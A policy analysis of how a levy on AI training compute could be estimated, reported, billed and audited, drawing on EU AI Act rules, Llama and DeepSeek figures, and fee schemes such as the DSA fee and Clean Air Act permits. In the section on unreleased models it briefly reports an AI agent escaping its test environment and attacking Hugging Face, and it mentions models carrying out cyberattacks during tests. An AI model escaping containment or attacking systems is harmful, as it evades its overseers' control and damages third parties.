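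The Commission restricts 6 × P × D to "large" dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. It counts a model as large if its parameters significantly outnumber one twelfth of the tokens in its input. This excludes almost no language models, because one twelfth of a 131,072-token input is about 11,000 and even small language models have hundreds of millions of parameters. The size of the attention term depends on the length of the input relative to the model's width, so levy rules should compare those two instead. Erben and colleagues would use the simple formula in most cases and switch to a detailed one if training moves mainly to inputs of over 100,000 tokens. Levy rules could do the same for each stage of training and specify the cut-off length.

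### Llama 3.1 405B by both methods

According to Meta's model card, the summary it publishes alongside the model, training took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. At their peak speed of 989 × 10^12 operations per second, the chips would have carried out 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. If utilisation was 50 per cent, as the Commission assumes in its worked examples, the hardware-based estimate is 5.5 × 10^25, 45 per cent higher than the architecture-based one.

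The two estimates agree if utilisation was 3.8 × 10^25 divided by 1.1 × 10^26, or about 35 per cent. Meta's paper reports utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent while training was under way, and useful training for more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time. Taking 90 per cent of that range gives 34 to 39 per cent, which includes the 35 per cent needed. The detailed operation count of 4.06 × 10^25 would need 37 per cent, which is also within the range. Most of the gap between the estimates therefore comes from assuming 50 per cent utilisation.

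Agreement between the two methods can be weak evidence that an estimate is right, because they are independent only if the utilisation figure doesn't come from the architecture-based count. Developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens they process each second by the operations per token, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. This already includes the architecture-based count, so putting the result into the hardware formula mostly returns the same answer, apart from downtime.

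### Models that use only some of their parameters

For a mixture-of-experts model, P has to be the number of parameters active for each token. The Commission's formula defines P as the total number of parameters, which works only because the formula is limited to dense models. Levy rules would have to specify which parameter count to use.

Counting all of a model's parameters, rather than only those active for each token, can greatly increase the estimate. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The active parameters give 3.3 × 10^24 operations, well below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The total would give 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times as much and well above the threshold. The gap is wider for Trinity Large, which *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual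 training data, lists with 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion. Its training took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations on the active count and would come to 4.1 × 10^25 on the total. At the illustrative rate, the charge would be $13,000 on the active count or $408,000 on the total.

The hardware-based estimate uses the 2.664 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reports for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. If the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, it can perform 1,979 trillion floating-point operations per second in 8-bit numbers and 989 trillion in 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek trained partly in 8-bit numbers. At 50 per cent utilisation, the 8-bit peak gives 9.5 × 10^24 operations and the 16-bit peak gives 4.7 × 10^24.

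The table compares the two methods for DeepSeek-V3 and three sizes of Llama. The hours for the two smaller Llama models also come from Meta's model card, and their token count, roughly 15 trillion, comes from Meta's paper.

| Model | Architecture-based (6 × P × D) | Hardware-based, assuming 50% | Ratio | Utilisation at which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 3.6 | 14% |
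| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 2.0 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 5.5 × 10^25 | 1.4 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit peak | 3.3 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 2.9 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16-bit peak | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.7 × 10^24 | 1.4 | 35% |

The figures in the last column reflect chip speed, downtime, the attention computation that the simple formula omits, and any training that the published hours include but the token count doesn't. Still, the choice of 50 per cent has legal consequences, because it puts the 70-billion-parameter Llama above the EU threshold, while an estimate from the model's size and data puts it below.

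### Where the errors come from

Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation between 20 and 60 per cent. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips, and the waiting tends to grow with the cluster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates a communication overhead of 10 to 15 per cent at 64 chips. Splitting a model into four stages, each on its own chips, adds another 15 to 25 per cent in idle time. When Meta doubled its cluster from 8,192 to 16,384 chips, utilisation fell from 43 to 41 per cent, and it was 38 per cent during the stage of training on long passages.

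Interruptions also lower utilisation. Meta recorded 466 of them in 54 days, although most needed little manual work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives utilisation of 21 per cent in steady running and 18 per cent when the slow periods after restarts are included. That is below the usual range, and the report dates from November 2026, so better chips have not eliminated low utilisation. By contrast, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, reports 56 per cent on a small cluster of 128 H100s. Applying that figure to the Beam run would overstate its training compute about threefold.

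A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, and many runs mix 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, so the peak is less certain than a data sheet suggests. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026), which monitored a run on 6,144 chips for 711 hours, uses an average that allows for the extra time a chip spends on the slower 16-bit format. For an H100 that does half its operations in each format, this effective peak is about 1,320 trillion FLOP per second, compared with a simple midpoint of 1,484 trillion. When the run used only 16-bit numbers, its reported utilisation rose because the calculation used a lower peak, even though the chips processed about as many tokens as before.

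Some chips can't reach their advertised peak speed. *LLMQ* (2025), a paper on training with consumer hardware, ran one large multiplication on NVIDIA's L40S and reached 270 trillion FLOP per second, about three quarters of the advertised 362 trillion. This doesn't distort the compute estimate as long as the estimator measures utilisation against the same peak that goes into the formula. *Deep Ignorance* reports its H100 speed as both 56 per cent of the advertised peak and 70 per cent of the highest speed that the chip achieves in practice. A developer that combined the 70 per cent with the advertised peak would overstate its operations by about 25 per cent. Levy rules could prevent this by listing an official peak speed for each chip and format, and requiring developers to measure utilisation against it.

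When two programs share a chip, developers can't currently measure each program's utilisation separately, according to Erben and colleagues. If one program trains in 16-bit numbers while another answers questions in 8-bit numbers, they suggest using the 8-bit peak for everything, which may overestimate the total. If it does, the developer would pay the levy on operations that its chips never performed. It could avoid this by running chargeable work on chips that do nothing else. Because utilisation can't be measured separately, records of chip activity also can't easily distinguish listed computation from exempt work such as recomputation.

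### Whether 30 per cent is achievable

The Commission asks providers for an estimate that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. It allows this margin because providers may have to estimate before training ends. They must also document their assumptions and uncertainties. A developer that reports 3.8 × 10^25 operations is therefore estimating that the true number lies between about 2.7 and 4.9 × 10^25.

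Developers can meet that standard with their own records, but not by assuming a typical utilisation. If the true figure for Llama 3.1 405B was 35 per cent, any assumption between about 27 and 49 per cent would pass, and the Commission's 50 per cent would narrowly fail. For the Beam run, at 18 per cent, only assumptions between about 14 and 26 per cent would pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to aim for more than 40 per cent, so assuming even a sensible target had been met could put an estimate far outside the margin.

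One of the Commission's own estimates may be too high. It is for an unnamed language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. Assuming 50 per cent utilisation, the Commission estimates that this was 6.5 × 10^23 operations. By the formula 6 × P × D, reaching that total would have taken about 108 trillion tokens, three times as many as for any other language model in the Commission's list. The chips probably ran much more slowly than the Commission assumed, or the hours covered other work. *ÜberWeb* puts Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model of the same size, at 5.4 × 10^22 operations. That is below the Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23, while the Commission's estimate for the unnamed model is well above it.

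Across published models, the two methods usually agree more closely than this. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models in the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation, whose developers had disclosed the necessary details, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They also cite earlier work by Epoch AI's researchers, which found differences of at most a factor of two even when some inputs were guesses. The gaps in the table above are wider because it applies the same utilisation to every model. But an average difference of 40 per cent is still more than the Commission's margin, so a developer can't assume that either method will be accurate enough without good data.

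Erben and colleagues recommend taking the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which leans towards the smaller one. For Llama 3.1 405B, with the assumed 50 per cent, this gives 4.5 × 10^25, about 18 per cent above the architecture-based figure. The result is worse than the architecture-based figure alone, because it mixes a calculation from exact inputs with one from a guess. Averaging makes sense when neither estimate is clearly better.

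They also prefer the hardware-based method for regulation in general, because it is simple, covers any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal their models' design. But they accept that only the architecture-based method can attribute operations to particular techniques, which is necessary if a levy charges only for listed kinds of computation. The architecture-based method is the better basis for charging for pre-training, where the developer knows the exact numbers of active parameters and tokens. The hardware-based method is more useful for work that doesn't fit a simple formula.

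### Models with undisclosed training

Outsiders use the same two formulas but have less information. In *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), Gupta, Walker and colleagues noted that most well-known commercial models had no published operation count. They listed third-party estimates for several, ranging from 3.9 × 10^24 operations for Anthropic's Claude 2 to 5.0 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.5. In 2025, Erben and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

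OpenAI's GPT-4 shows how such an estimate works. Erben and colleagues cite a report that its training used about 25,000 of NVIDIA's older A100 chips, and the Commission uses a peak of about 300 trillion FLOP per second for that chip. Large training runs usually last two to four months, and utilisation is usually between 20 and 60 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives about 8 × 10^24 operations with the lowest values and about 4.7 × 10^25 with the highest, a sixfold range. Three months at 35 per cent gives 2.0 × 10^25, close to the third-party estimate of 2.2 × 10^25 that Gupta and colleagues list. This agreement isn't strong evidence that either estimate is right, because both may depend on the same report about the chips.

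Training compute can also be estimated from spending, by working out how many GPU-hours the money would buy. DeepSeek valued its H800s at a rental price of $2 an hour. At that price, $100 million would buy 50 million GPU-hours on H100s, or about 6 × 10^25 operations at 35 per cent utilisation. But published spending figures often include experiments and staff, or exclude them without any indication. DeepSeek's total of $5.6 million excludes earlier research and trial runs.

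The range is just as wide for larger clusters. In July 2024, xAI's cluster in Memphis became the first to reach 100,000 H100s, according to Erben and colleagues. A developer that used all of those chips on one model would carry out just over 10^26 operations in two months at 20 per cent utilisation, or 6 × 10^26 in four months at 60 per cent. Both totals exceed the American threshold, but at the illustrative rate the developer's bill could be anywhere from $1 million to $6 million. Outside estimates can therefore help an authority decide which firms to question, but they are too rough to set a charge.

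### When reinforcement learning takes a large share

DeepSeek-V3's training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, of which only 5,000, or 0.2 per cent, came after pre-training and the extension to longer passages. An estimator could ignore this later training for V3, but ignoring it for R1 would miss about a fifth of the total.

Reinforcement learning complicates the architecture-based method because the model writes many attempts and may learn from only some of them. Writing a token takes a forward pass, or two operations per active parameter, while training on it takes six. Suppose a model with 200 billion active parameters writes 20 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on 5 trillion of them. Writing takes 2 × 200 × 10^9 × 20 × 10^12 = 8 × 10^24 operations, and training takes 6 × 200 × 10^9 × 5 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^24. The total is 1.4 × 10^25 operations, and an estimate that counted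 only the training tokens would give less than half of that.

Developers can log both token counts as they go, so they can still calculate the total. Outsiders rarely know either count. An outsider who counted only pre-training would wrongly put the hypothetical model from the previous section below the American threshold.

The hardware-based method automatically includes the attempts a model writes during reinforcement learning, because it counts all the work the chips do. But utilisation is usually lower in reinforcement learning than in pre-training, because models usually write one token at a time and the chips spend more time moving data and less time calculating. If the chips wrote the attempts at 10 per cent of their peak speed and the estimator assumed 35 per cent, the estimate for that stage would be 3.5 times the true figure. Some developers also run the writing and the training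 on the same chips in different number formats, and nobody can measure the two separately in that case. The most reliable approach for a levy is to require developers to log the number of tokens written, tokens trained on and active parameters for each reinforcement learning run.

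## Having developers report the figure

The developer has the best records of tokens, chips and hours, so a levy on training compute depends on the developer reporting them. The EU already requires developers of the largest models to report a training compute figure, but California and New York do not ask for one.

### What the EU requires

Under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run starts, because they have to allocate chips in advance. A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life. The notification gives the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describes how the provider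 arrived at it. Providers file it through EU SEND, a platform the Commission uses to keep submissions confidential.

If a provider argues in its notification that the model poses no systemic risk, its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission agrees, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. A levy could work the same way, so that a developer could not delay payment by contesting its status.

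Annex XI of the Act lists the technical information that providers must document for each general-purpose model, including models below 10^25 operations. This includes the computational resources used for training, the training time, and the known or estimated energy consumption. Providers must keep the documentation up to date and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk.

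The EU therefore receives a forecast automatically, but the final count stays in the developer's files until the AI Office asks for it. A levy would require the developer to send both.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, each request must give its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for a wrong or misleading answer. Under Article 101, a provider that ignores a request or answers it misleadingly risks a fine of up to €15 million, or 3 per cent of turnover if that is more. The same maximum applies to a provider that fails to notify, and the Commission can then itself classify the model.

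These fines are far larger than any saving from underreporting at the rates discussed so far. A developer that underreported enough to halve a $2 million bill would save $1 million and risk a fine of at least $15 million. The fine for a false levy return could be much smaller and still deter underreporting, provided the authority had a reasonable chance of detecting it.

### Notifications and information requests since August 2025

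The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes the intervening year as one of "technical compliance dialogues", in which the AI Office received information from providers and discussed their practices with them. In March 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quoted an official who found some smaller providers forthcoming and larger ones hesitant to share information.

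Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets. The Commission's account of the first year includes neither a list nor the number of notifications, so outsiders can't tell which developers have filed a compute figure. When the AI Office sent its first information requests in August 2026, it asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions, so it evidently has a working list.

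Those requests went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported them on the 26th. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which in some other parts of the Act means that the recipient need not answer, but Mondaq describes them as legally binding for providers of general-purpose models.

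One set of questions covered safety, security and independent external evaluation. The other went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data, and covered copyright and those summaries. None of the reported questions concerned training compute. By October the Commission was also seeking information from OpenAI and Anthropic about cyberattacks that their models had carried out during tests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarised a November open letter in which three civil society groups pointed out that the Act's heaviest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to check such claims, including those about compute.

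### California and New York

California's SB 53 does not require developers to disclose training compute, so leaving it out would not expose them to the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish details such as the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, and its intended uses. Large frontier developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and send summaries of the risks from using models internally to the state. New York's disclosure statement does not include training compute either.

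In both states, a company that registers or publishes as a frontier developer tells the authorities only that at least one of its models used more than 10^26 operations. The federal government came closer to collecting actual figures in September 2024, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies report quarterly on any training run above 10^26 operations that they had done or planned to do in the next six months. The bureau never finalized the proposal, and the order behind it, Executive Order 14110, is no longer in force.

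### When a developer knows its total

Erben and colleagues identify six points in a project at which a developer can improve its estimate of how much compute a model will use. The last column of the table adds what a levy authority could do at each point.

| Point | Timing | What the developer knows | Use for a levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Approximate model size, most compute available | Budget forecast |
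| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Architecture, rough size, amount of data | Revised forecast |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested architecture and training settings | None |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration, chips committed | Provisional bill |
| Training start | Day 0 | First measured use of compute | Start of logging |
| Training completion | Usually 2–6 months after the start | Final compute | Final figure |

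They recommend that developers notify at resource commitment, when the estimate is reliable but most of the money is still unspent. But the table puts this point at no more than two weeks before training, while their summary recommends notifying when compute allocation is final, "typically 3-4 weeks" before. A levy should therefore require the filing when resources are committed, rather than a fixed number of weeks before training.

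The two-week limit in the EU Act also lets the timing of notice vary. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers typically know a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before pre-training begins. A developer that finds out three weeks ahead must notify at least a week before the run starts, but one that finds out a week ahead may notify as late as a week after it starts. This makes little difference to a billing authority, but an evaluator that needs a month to hire staff and reserve chips would want the forecast earlier.

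### A billing calendar

Suppose a developer commits 40,000 H100 chips in mid-February to a run starting on 1 March. It expects 40 per cent utilisation and plans for between 90 and 120 days of pre-training, followed by reinforcement learning of 2 × 10^25 operations. By the hardware-based formula, the whole project will take between 1.43 × 10^26 and 1.84 × 10^26 operations. The steps would then be:

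1. **Provisional bill, at commitment.** The developer files its forecast, and the authority bills the midpoint. At the illustrative rate of one dollar per 10^20 operations, that is $1.64 million.
2. **Final figure, when the model is finished.** Pre-training ends on 19 June, after 110 days at 36 per cent utilisation, and reinforcement learning goes as planned. The total is 1.55 × 10^26 operations, so the authority refunds about $80,000.
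3. **Correction, within a set period.** A year later, a review finds that utilisation was really 38 per cent. The developer owes another $75,000, with interest.

Billing only at the end would be simpler, but the money would arrive just as the evaluators should be starting work. The filings at commitment and completion also fit the schedule Erben and colleagues recommend for safety purposes, with an initial notice, a fuller one after training and another when the model is final. The initial notice would include the number and type of chips in each phase, the expected utilisation, the method and assumptions behind the estimate, the shortest and longest planned durations, and a timeline. A levy authority could reuse this list almost unchanged and use the two durations to set the range for the provisional bill.

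The EU's level of precision is enough only for the first step. Rounding a final count of 1.55 × 10^26 to two significant figures would give 1.6 × 10^26 and add nearly $50,000 to the developer's bill. The Commission's 30 per cent margin matters more, because the correct bill for a reported 1.6 × 10^26 could then be anywhere between $1.1 million and $2.1 million. The final return should give the unrounded logged totals for each kind of chargeable work.

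Corrections are harder to handle when developers share a fixed budget. Suppose two developers split $12 million in proportion to forecasts of 1.4 × 10^26 and 2.1 × 10^26 operations, so the first pays $4.8 million and the second $7.2 million. If the first developer's final count is 1.05 × 10^26, its share falls to $4 million, and the second owes $800,000 more even though its figures haven't changed. The authority could avoid reopening other firms' bills by carrying the difference into the next year's budget. New York's Financial Services Law lets insurers pay in instalments based on estimated expenses, settle the balance once the department knows its actual costs, and take any overpayment as a refund or credit.

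The authority also has to decide whether to make bills public. If the rate is public, anyone who sees a bill of $1.55 million can work out that the developer used 1.55 × 10^26 operations, a number that most developers keep secret. Publishing the levy's total revenue and the names of the payers, but not individual bills, would protect each developer's figure when there are many payers. If there are only two, each can subtract its own bill from the total to learn the other's.

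### Models that are never released, and models that never stop training

The EU's duties apply to providers that place a model on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. A levy based on release would miss models that a company keeps for its own use, which can still do harm. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that in July an agent built on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

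The levy should therefore fall due when training finishes, whether or not the developer releases the model. A developer that abandons a run could reclaim its provisional payment by certifying that it has deleted the weights and will not use the run's outputs in later training. If it were later found to have kept the weights, it would owe the levy plus a penalty for false certification.

Continuous training has no clear point at which to send the final bill. For safety notifications, Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer should report when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set time. For billing, it is easier to ask for a regular return covering the operations in each period. If a developer adds 3 × 10^25 operations to the same model every quarter, its running total is 9 × 10^25 after three quarters, below the American threshold, and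 1.2 × 10^26 after four. The developer would owe $1.2 million for the whole year after its fourth return, and $300,000 after each later one.

The European Commission's guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model throughout its life, including later updates. A levy return could do the same, with one account for each large pre-training run and a line for every chat version, coding version or update that starts from its weights. The filing would then match the ledger that prevents double charging, and the developer wouldn't need to decide when an update becomes a new model.

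### The Digital Services Act fee

The EU already charges large online platforms and search engines in proportion to their user numbers, which the companies estimate themselves. Under the Digital Services Act, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU pay an annual fee to fund the European Commission's supervision. The fee is capped at 0.05 per cent of the company's worldwide net income. Companies must publish their average user numbers at least every six months.

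As with compute, the fee needs a more exact count than the threshold does, and companies can reasonably disagree about what counts as a user, for instance when one person has two devices. For the first fees, in November 2023, the Commission used a common counting method and set it out in its decisions to individual companies. TikTok objected that the method relied on flawed third-party estimates, and both TikTok and Meta went to court.

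On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the fee decisions against both companies. It held that the counting method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the Council can block. The Commission had instead used decisions addressed to single companies. The court based its judgment on this legal form, not on the accuracy of the user counts. To avoid a gap in funding, it kept the decisions in effect for at most twelve months after the judgment became final. The Commission called the necessary change a formal correction of procedure and said it would put the method into a delegated act.

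The judgment means that lawmakers creating a compute levy must settle who may define an operation, and by what kind of rule, before anyone sends a bill. The EU's current counting rules would not be enough, because they appear only in non-binding guidelines. A European levy would need new legislation, which should expressly empower the Commission to set the counting method as well as the price. The EU judgment has no force in New York, but the office there would still be safer setting the basis for its charge by regulation than explaining it in the first invoice.

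This also affects the yearly revision of the closed list. If the list is in a delegated act under the AI Act's usual procedure, the Parliament and the Council have three months to object and can extend that by another three. For a revised list to apply from 1 January, the Commission would have to send it to them by the end of September, or by the end of June to allow for an extension. Developers would not be charged for new training techniques in the meantime.

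### Air-permit fees

The United States has charged for estimated quantities for much longer. Title V of the Clean Air Act, added in 1990, requires large industrial sources of pollution to hold operating permits and pay fees that cover the cost of the permit programme. The statute presumes that a state collects enough if its fees amount to $25 per ton of regulated pollutant, adjusted for inflation since 1989, which is now more than $60. States don't have to count more than 4,000 tons a year of any one pollutant from the same source, and they may choose a different kind of fee if it raises enough money.

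Few factories can weigh their emissions, so they have to estimate them. Where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a permit programme itself, each source files an annual worksheet of its actual emissions in the previous calendar year, certified by a responsible official. If the source has the monitoring or test results that its permit requires, it has to use them. Otherwise it calculates the tonnage from its operating hours, production rates, pollution controls and materials, much as the hardware-based method calculates training compute from chips and hours. A source that fails to pay the EPA owes a penalty of 50 per cent of the fee, plus interest.

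A compute return could copy most of this. A named executive would certify it, and the rules would rank the permitted methods instead of leaving the choice to the developer. Developers would use logged tokens and active parameters where the work fits the formula, then chip-hours with measured utilisation, and chip-hours with assumed utilisation only as a last resort.

The EPA's emission factors show why a levy should rely on assumptions only as a last resort. These factors are typical amounts of pollution per unit of activity, such as per ton of coal burned. The agency warns that, because they are averages, about half of all sources may emit more than the factor for their activity. A source with unusually dirty equipment would pay less by using the average than by measuring. If a levy assumed average utilisation, developers with above-average utilisation would have the same reason not to measure.

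The authority could remove that incentive by setting the assumed figure high. If it were 60 per cent, the top of the usual range, the developer in the billing example would owe $2.26 million for pre-training instead of the $1.35 million based on its first measured return. Keeping good records would then be cheaper, and a developer that lost them could still file a return.

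## Checking the reported figure

A high assumed utilisation gives developers a reason to keep records, but a developer with good records can still report a false number. How much it gains depends on how the law uses the number. If duties apply only above a threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer at 1.05 × 10^26 could escape them by taking 5 per cent off its count, while a developer at 2 × 10^27 would gain nothing unless it hid 95 per cent. If the law charges for each operation, every payer saves money on each one it leaves out. At the illustrative rate of one dollar per 10^20 operations, the larger developer owes $20 million and would save $6 million by leaving out 30 per cent.

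If developers share a fixed budget, one that underreports its compute raises the others' bills. Suppose two developers split $12 million in proportion to their training compute of 2 × 10^27 and 6 × 10^27 operations, so they owe $3 million and $9 million. If the larger one reports only half its operations, its bill falls by 20 per cent to $7.2 million, and the smaller one's rises by 60 per cent to $4.8 million. The smaller developer has good reason to complain, but it can't see its competitor's records.

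A penalty deters under-reporting only if the authority catches enough false returns. If a developer that is caught has to pay the missing amount plus a penalty of the same size, under-reporting still saves it money on average unless the authority catches at least half of all false returns. With a penalty of ten times the missing amount, catching one in ten would be enough. Large penalties can make up for weak checks, but a court will want good evidence before it upholds one.

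The European Commission's 30 per cent margin would also let a developer reduce its bill without lying outright. A developer that thinks its true total is 1.55 × 10^26 could arguably report 1.2 × 10^26, since adding 30 per cent gives 1.56 × 10^26. That would cut its bill by 23 per cent.

### How much proof a bill needs

A rough estimate can show that a run is over a threshold, but it isn't precise enough to set the final bill. It could still be enough to start an audit if the levy, like the EU AI Act, put the burden of proof on the developer. An authority with only a rough range would bill the developer at the top of that range, and the developer would have to produce records to lower the bill. Those records would have to be accurate to within a few per cent, because a 5 per cent error on a $20 million bill is $1 million. A penalty for fraud would also require evidence that the developer knew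 its figure was false.

### One run and three false returns

Erben and colleagues distinguish under-reporting, where a developer declares a run but understates its compute, from not declaring the run at all. An example shows which checks would expose under-reporting.

Suppose a developer rents 500,000 H100 chips from an unrelated cloud company for 120 days and runs them at 39 per cent utilisation. It uses them only to pre-train a model with 4 trillion active parameters on 83 trillion tokens. Both estimation methods give 2 × 10^27 operations, and the developer owes $20 million. The table shows three false returns the developer might file instead of a correct one.

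| Understatement | Reported operations | Levy saved | What the developer claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 1.4 × 10^27 | $6 million | 27 per cent utilisation, 58 trillion tokens |
| Twofold | 1 × 10^27 | $10 million | 19.5 per cent utilisation, 42 trillion tokens |
| Tenfold | 2 × 10^26 | $18 million | 50,000 chips, 8.3 trillion tokens |

Utilisation is the easiest figure to falsify because it doesn't appear on any invoice. A developer whose true utilisation is 39 per cent could claim 27 per cent without seeming unusual. It could even claim 19.5 per cent, which is higher than the 18 per cent in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. To understate its total tenfold through utilisation alone, it would have to claim 3.9 per cent, which no auditor would believe, so it would need to deny using most of its chips instead. All three understated totals are still above 10^26, so none of these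 lies would matter under a threshold set at that level.

### Comparing the developer's two estimates

Erben and colleagues recommend that developers report both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate of training compute. They suggest treating a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, since honest estimates can differ by up to a factor of two.

This is far too loose for billing. If the developer in the example falsified only its hardware-based figure, the gaps would be 1.4, 2 and 10. The first is the average for honest estimates, the second is at the edge of the honest range, and the third reaches the limit of ten but does not exceed it. Lowering the limit to just above two would expose the tenfold understatement but not the twofold one. If the honest hardware-based estimate were twice the other estimate, the developer could even divide it by four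 and still show a gap of only two.

A provider that cheated carefully would also change both estimates by the same proportion, as in the table, leaving no gap. Erben and colleagues accept that this method can't detect fraudulent reporting, because the authority can only compare the provider's information with other information from the provider.

The comparison is more useful for finding honest mistakes, though it can miss large ones. For example, counting all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters instead of just the active ones would give a figure about 6 to 13 times the hardware-based estimate, depending on the number format, so a tenfold limit might not catch the error.

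### Energy records

An authority can estimate chip-hours from electricity use and compare the estimate with the return. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip including cooling and other equipment. In the example, 500,000 chips would use about 1.44 billion kilowatt-hours in 120 days. The return that understates chip-hours tenfold implies only 144 million, so the electricity bill would show the discrepancy.

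The electricity bill would not expose the other two returns, because the chips did run for all the hours the developer reported. A chip that spends more time waiting for data draws somewhat less power, but estimating the number of operations from that difference would require a reliable conversion. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no published error rates even for the simpler task of recognising AI training from power use. Power readings from training can resemble those from climate simulation or financial modelling.

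The energy consumption that providers document under the AI Act may be an estimate based on the computing resources they used, in which case using it to check the reported compute would be circular. Electricity bills are better evidence, although a site's meter also covers any other work done there.

### Cloud providers' records

Cloud companies already record each customer's chip type, chip-hours, network connections and power draw for billing and maintenance. Ansari rates using these records for monitoring as possible today. Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that an authority could convert billed chip-hours into operations.

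The conversion gives an upper limit. In the example, the invoices show 1.44 billion chip-hours, which at peak speed would be 5.1 × 10^27 operations. The invoices disprove the claim of 50,000 chips, but they are consistent with any utilisation up to 100 per cent. Erben and colleagues suggest narrowing the range with data on traffic within and between chips.

An auditor also has to know what the chips were doing. Ansari cites software that used signals such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. It may also have trouble with reinforcement learning, because a model does much the same computation when writing practice attempts as when answering customers, though only the practice attempts would be chargeable under the closed list.

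Cloud records lose most of their value when the developer and the cloud provider are the same company. Google, for example, trains its Gemini models on its own chips, so the company that owes the levy would also supply the usage data. Egan and Heim suggest that companies with large in-house computing capacity could keep the same records as cloud providers, but those records would still need an independent check.

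Developers can also split their work among several cloud companies. Ansari gives the example of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022 that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train. In theory, its developers could have presented the work as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. The levy authority could add the jobs up if it had records from every company involved, but it would first have to know which companies to ask.

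### Financial accounts and chip ledgers

An ordinary financial audit can find suppliers missing from the developer's report. The auditor would compare the developer's invoices for chips, cloud services and electricity with the sellers' records to work out how many chip-hours the developer owned or rented in a year. The auditor would then check that total against the developer's ledger of jobs, in which every chip-hour must appear as training, experiments, answering users, maintenance or idle time.

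At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run in the example cost about $2.9 billion. A return that understated the run's compute tenfold would leave $2.6 billion of that spending unexplained. The developer could hide the gap only by falsifying its accounts too, which would mislead its investors and might lose it a tax deduction. This check also works for a company that owns its data centres, because the chips are on its balance sheet.

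A developer could mislabel chip-hours more easily than hide them. It could record half of a training run as experiments or as answering users, both of which are exempt, and the ledger would still add up. The auditor would have to sample the exempt jobs and check whether any of them saved weights or data that the developer later used for training. The ledger would not help the auditor check utilisation, so the 30 per cent and twofold returns would still pass.

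### Training logs and reruns

An auditor needs records from inside the run to check utilisation. Training software normally logs how many tokens it has processed and how long each step took, and developers save copies of the weights at intervals in case of a crash. The auditor could rerun a short stretch from one of those copies with the same data, then compare the speed and the resulting weights with the log. In the example, the chips would process tokens at a rate of 83 trillion in 120 days, not 58 or 42 trillion.

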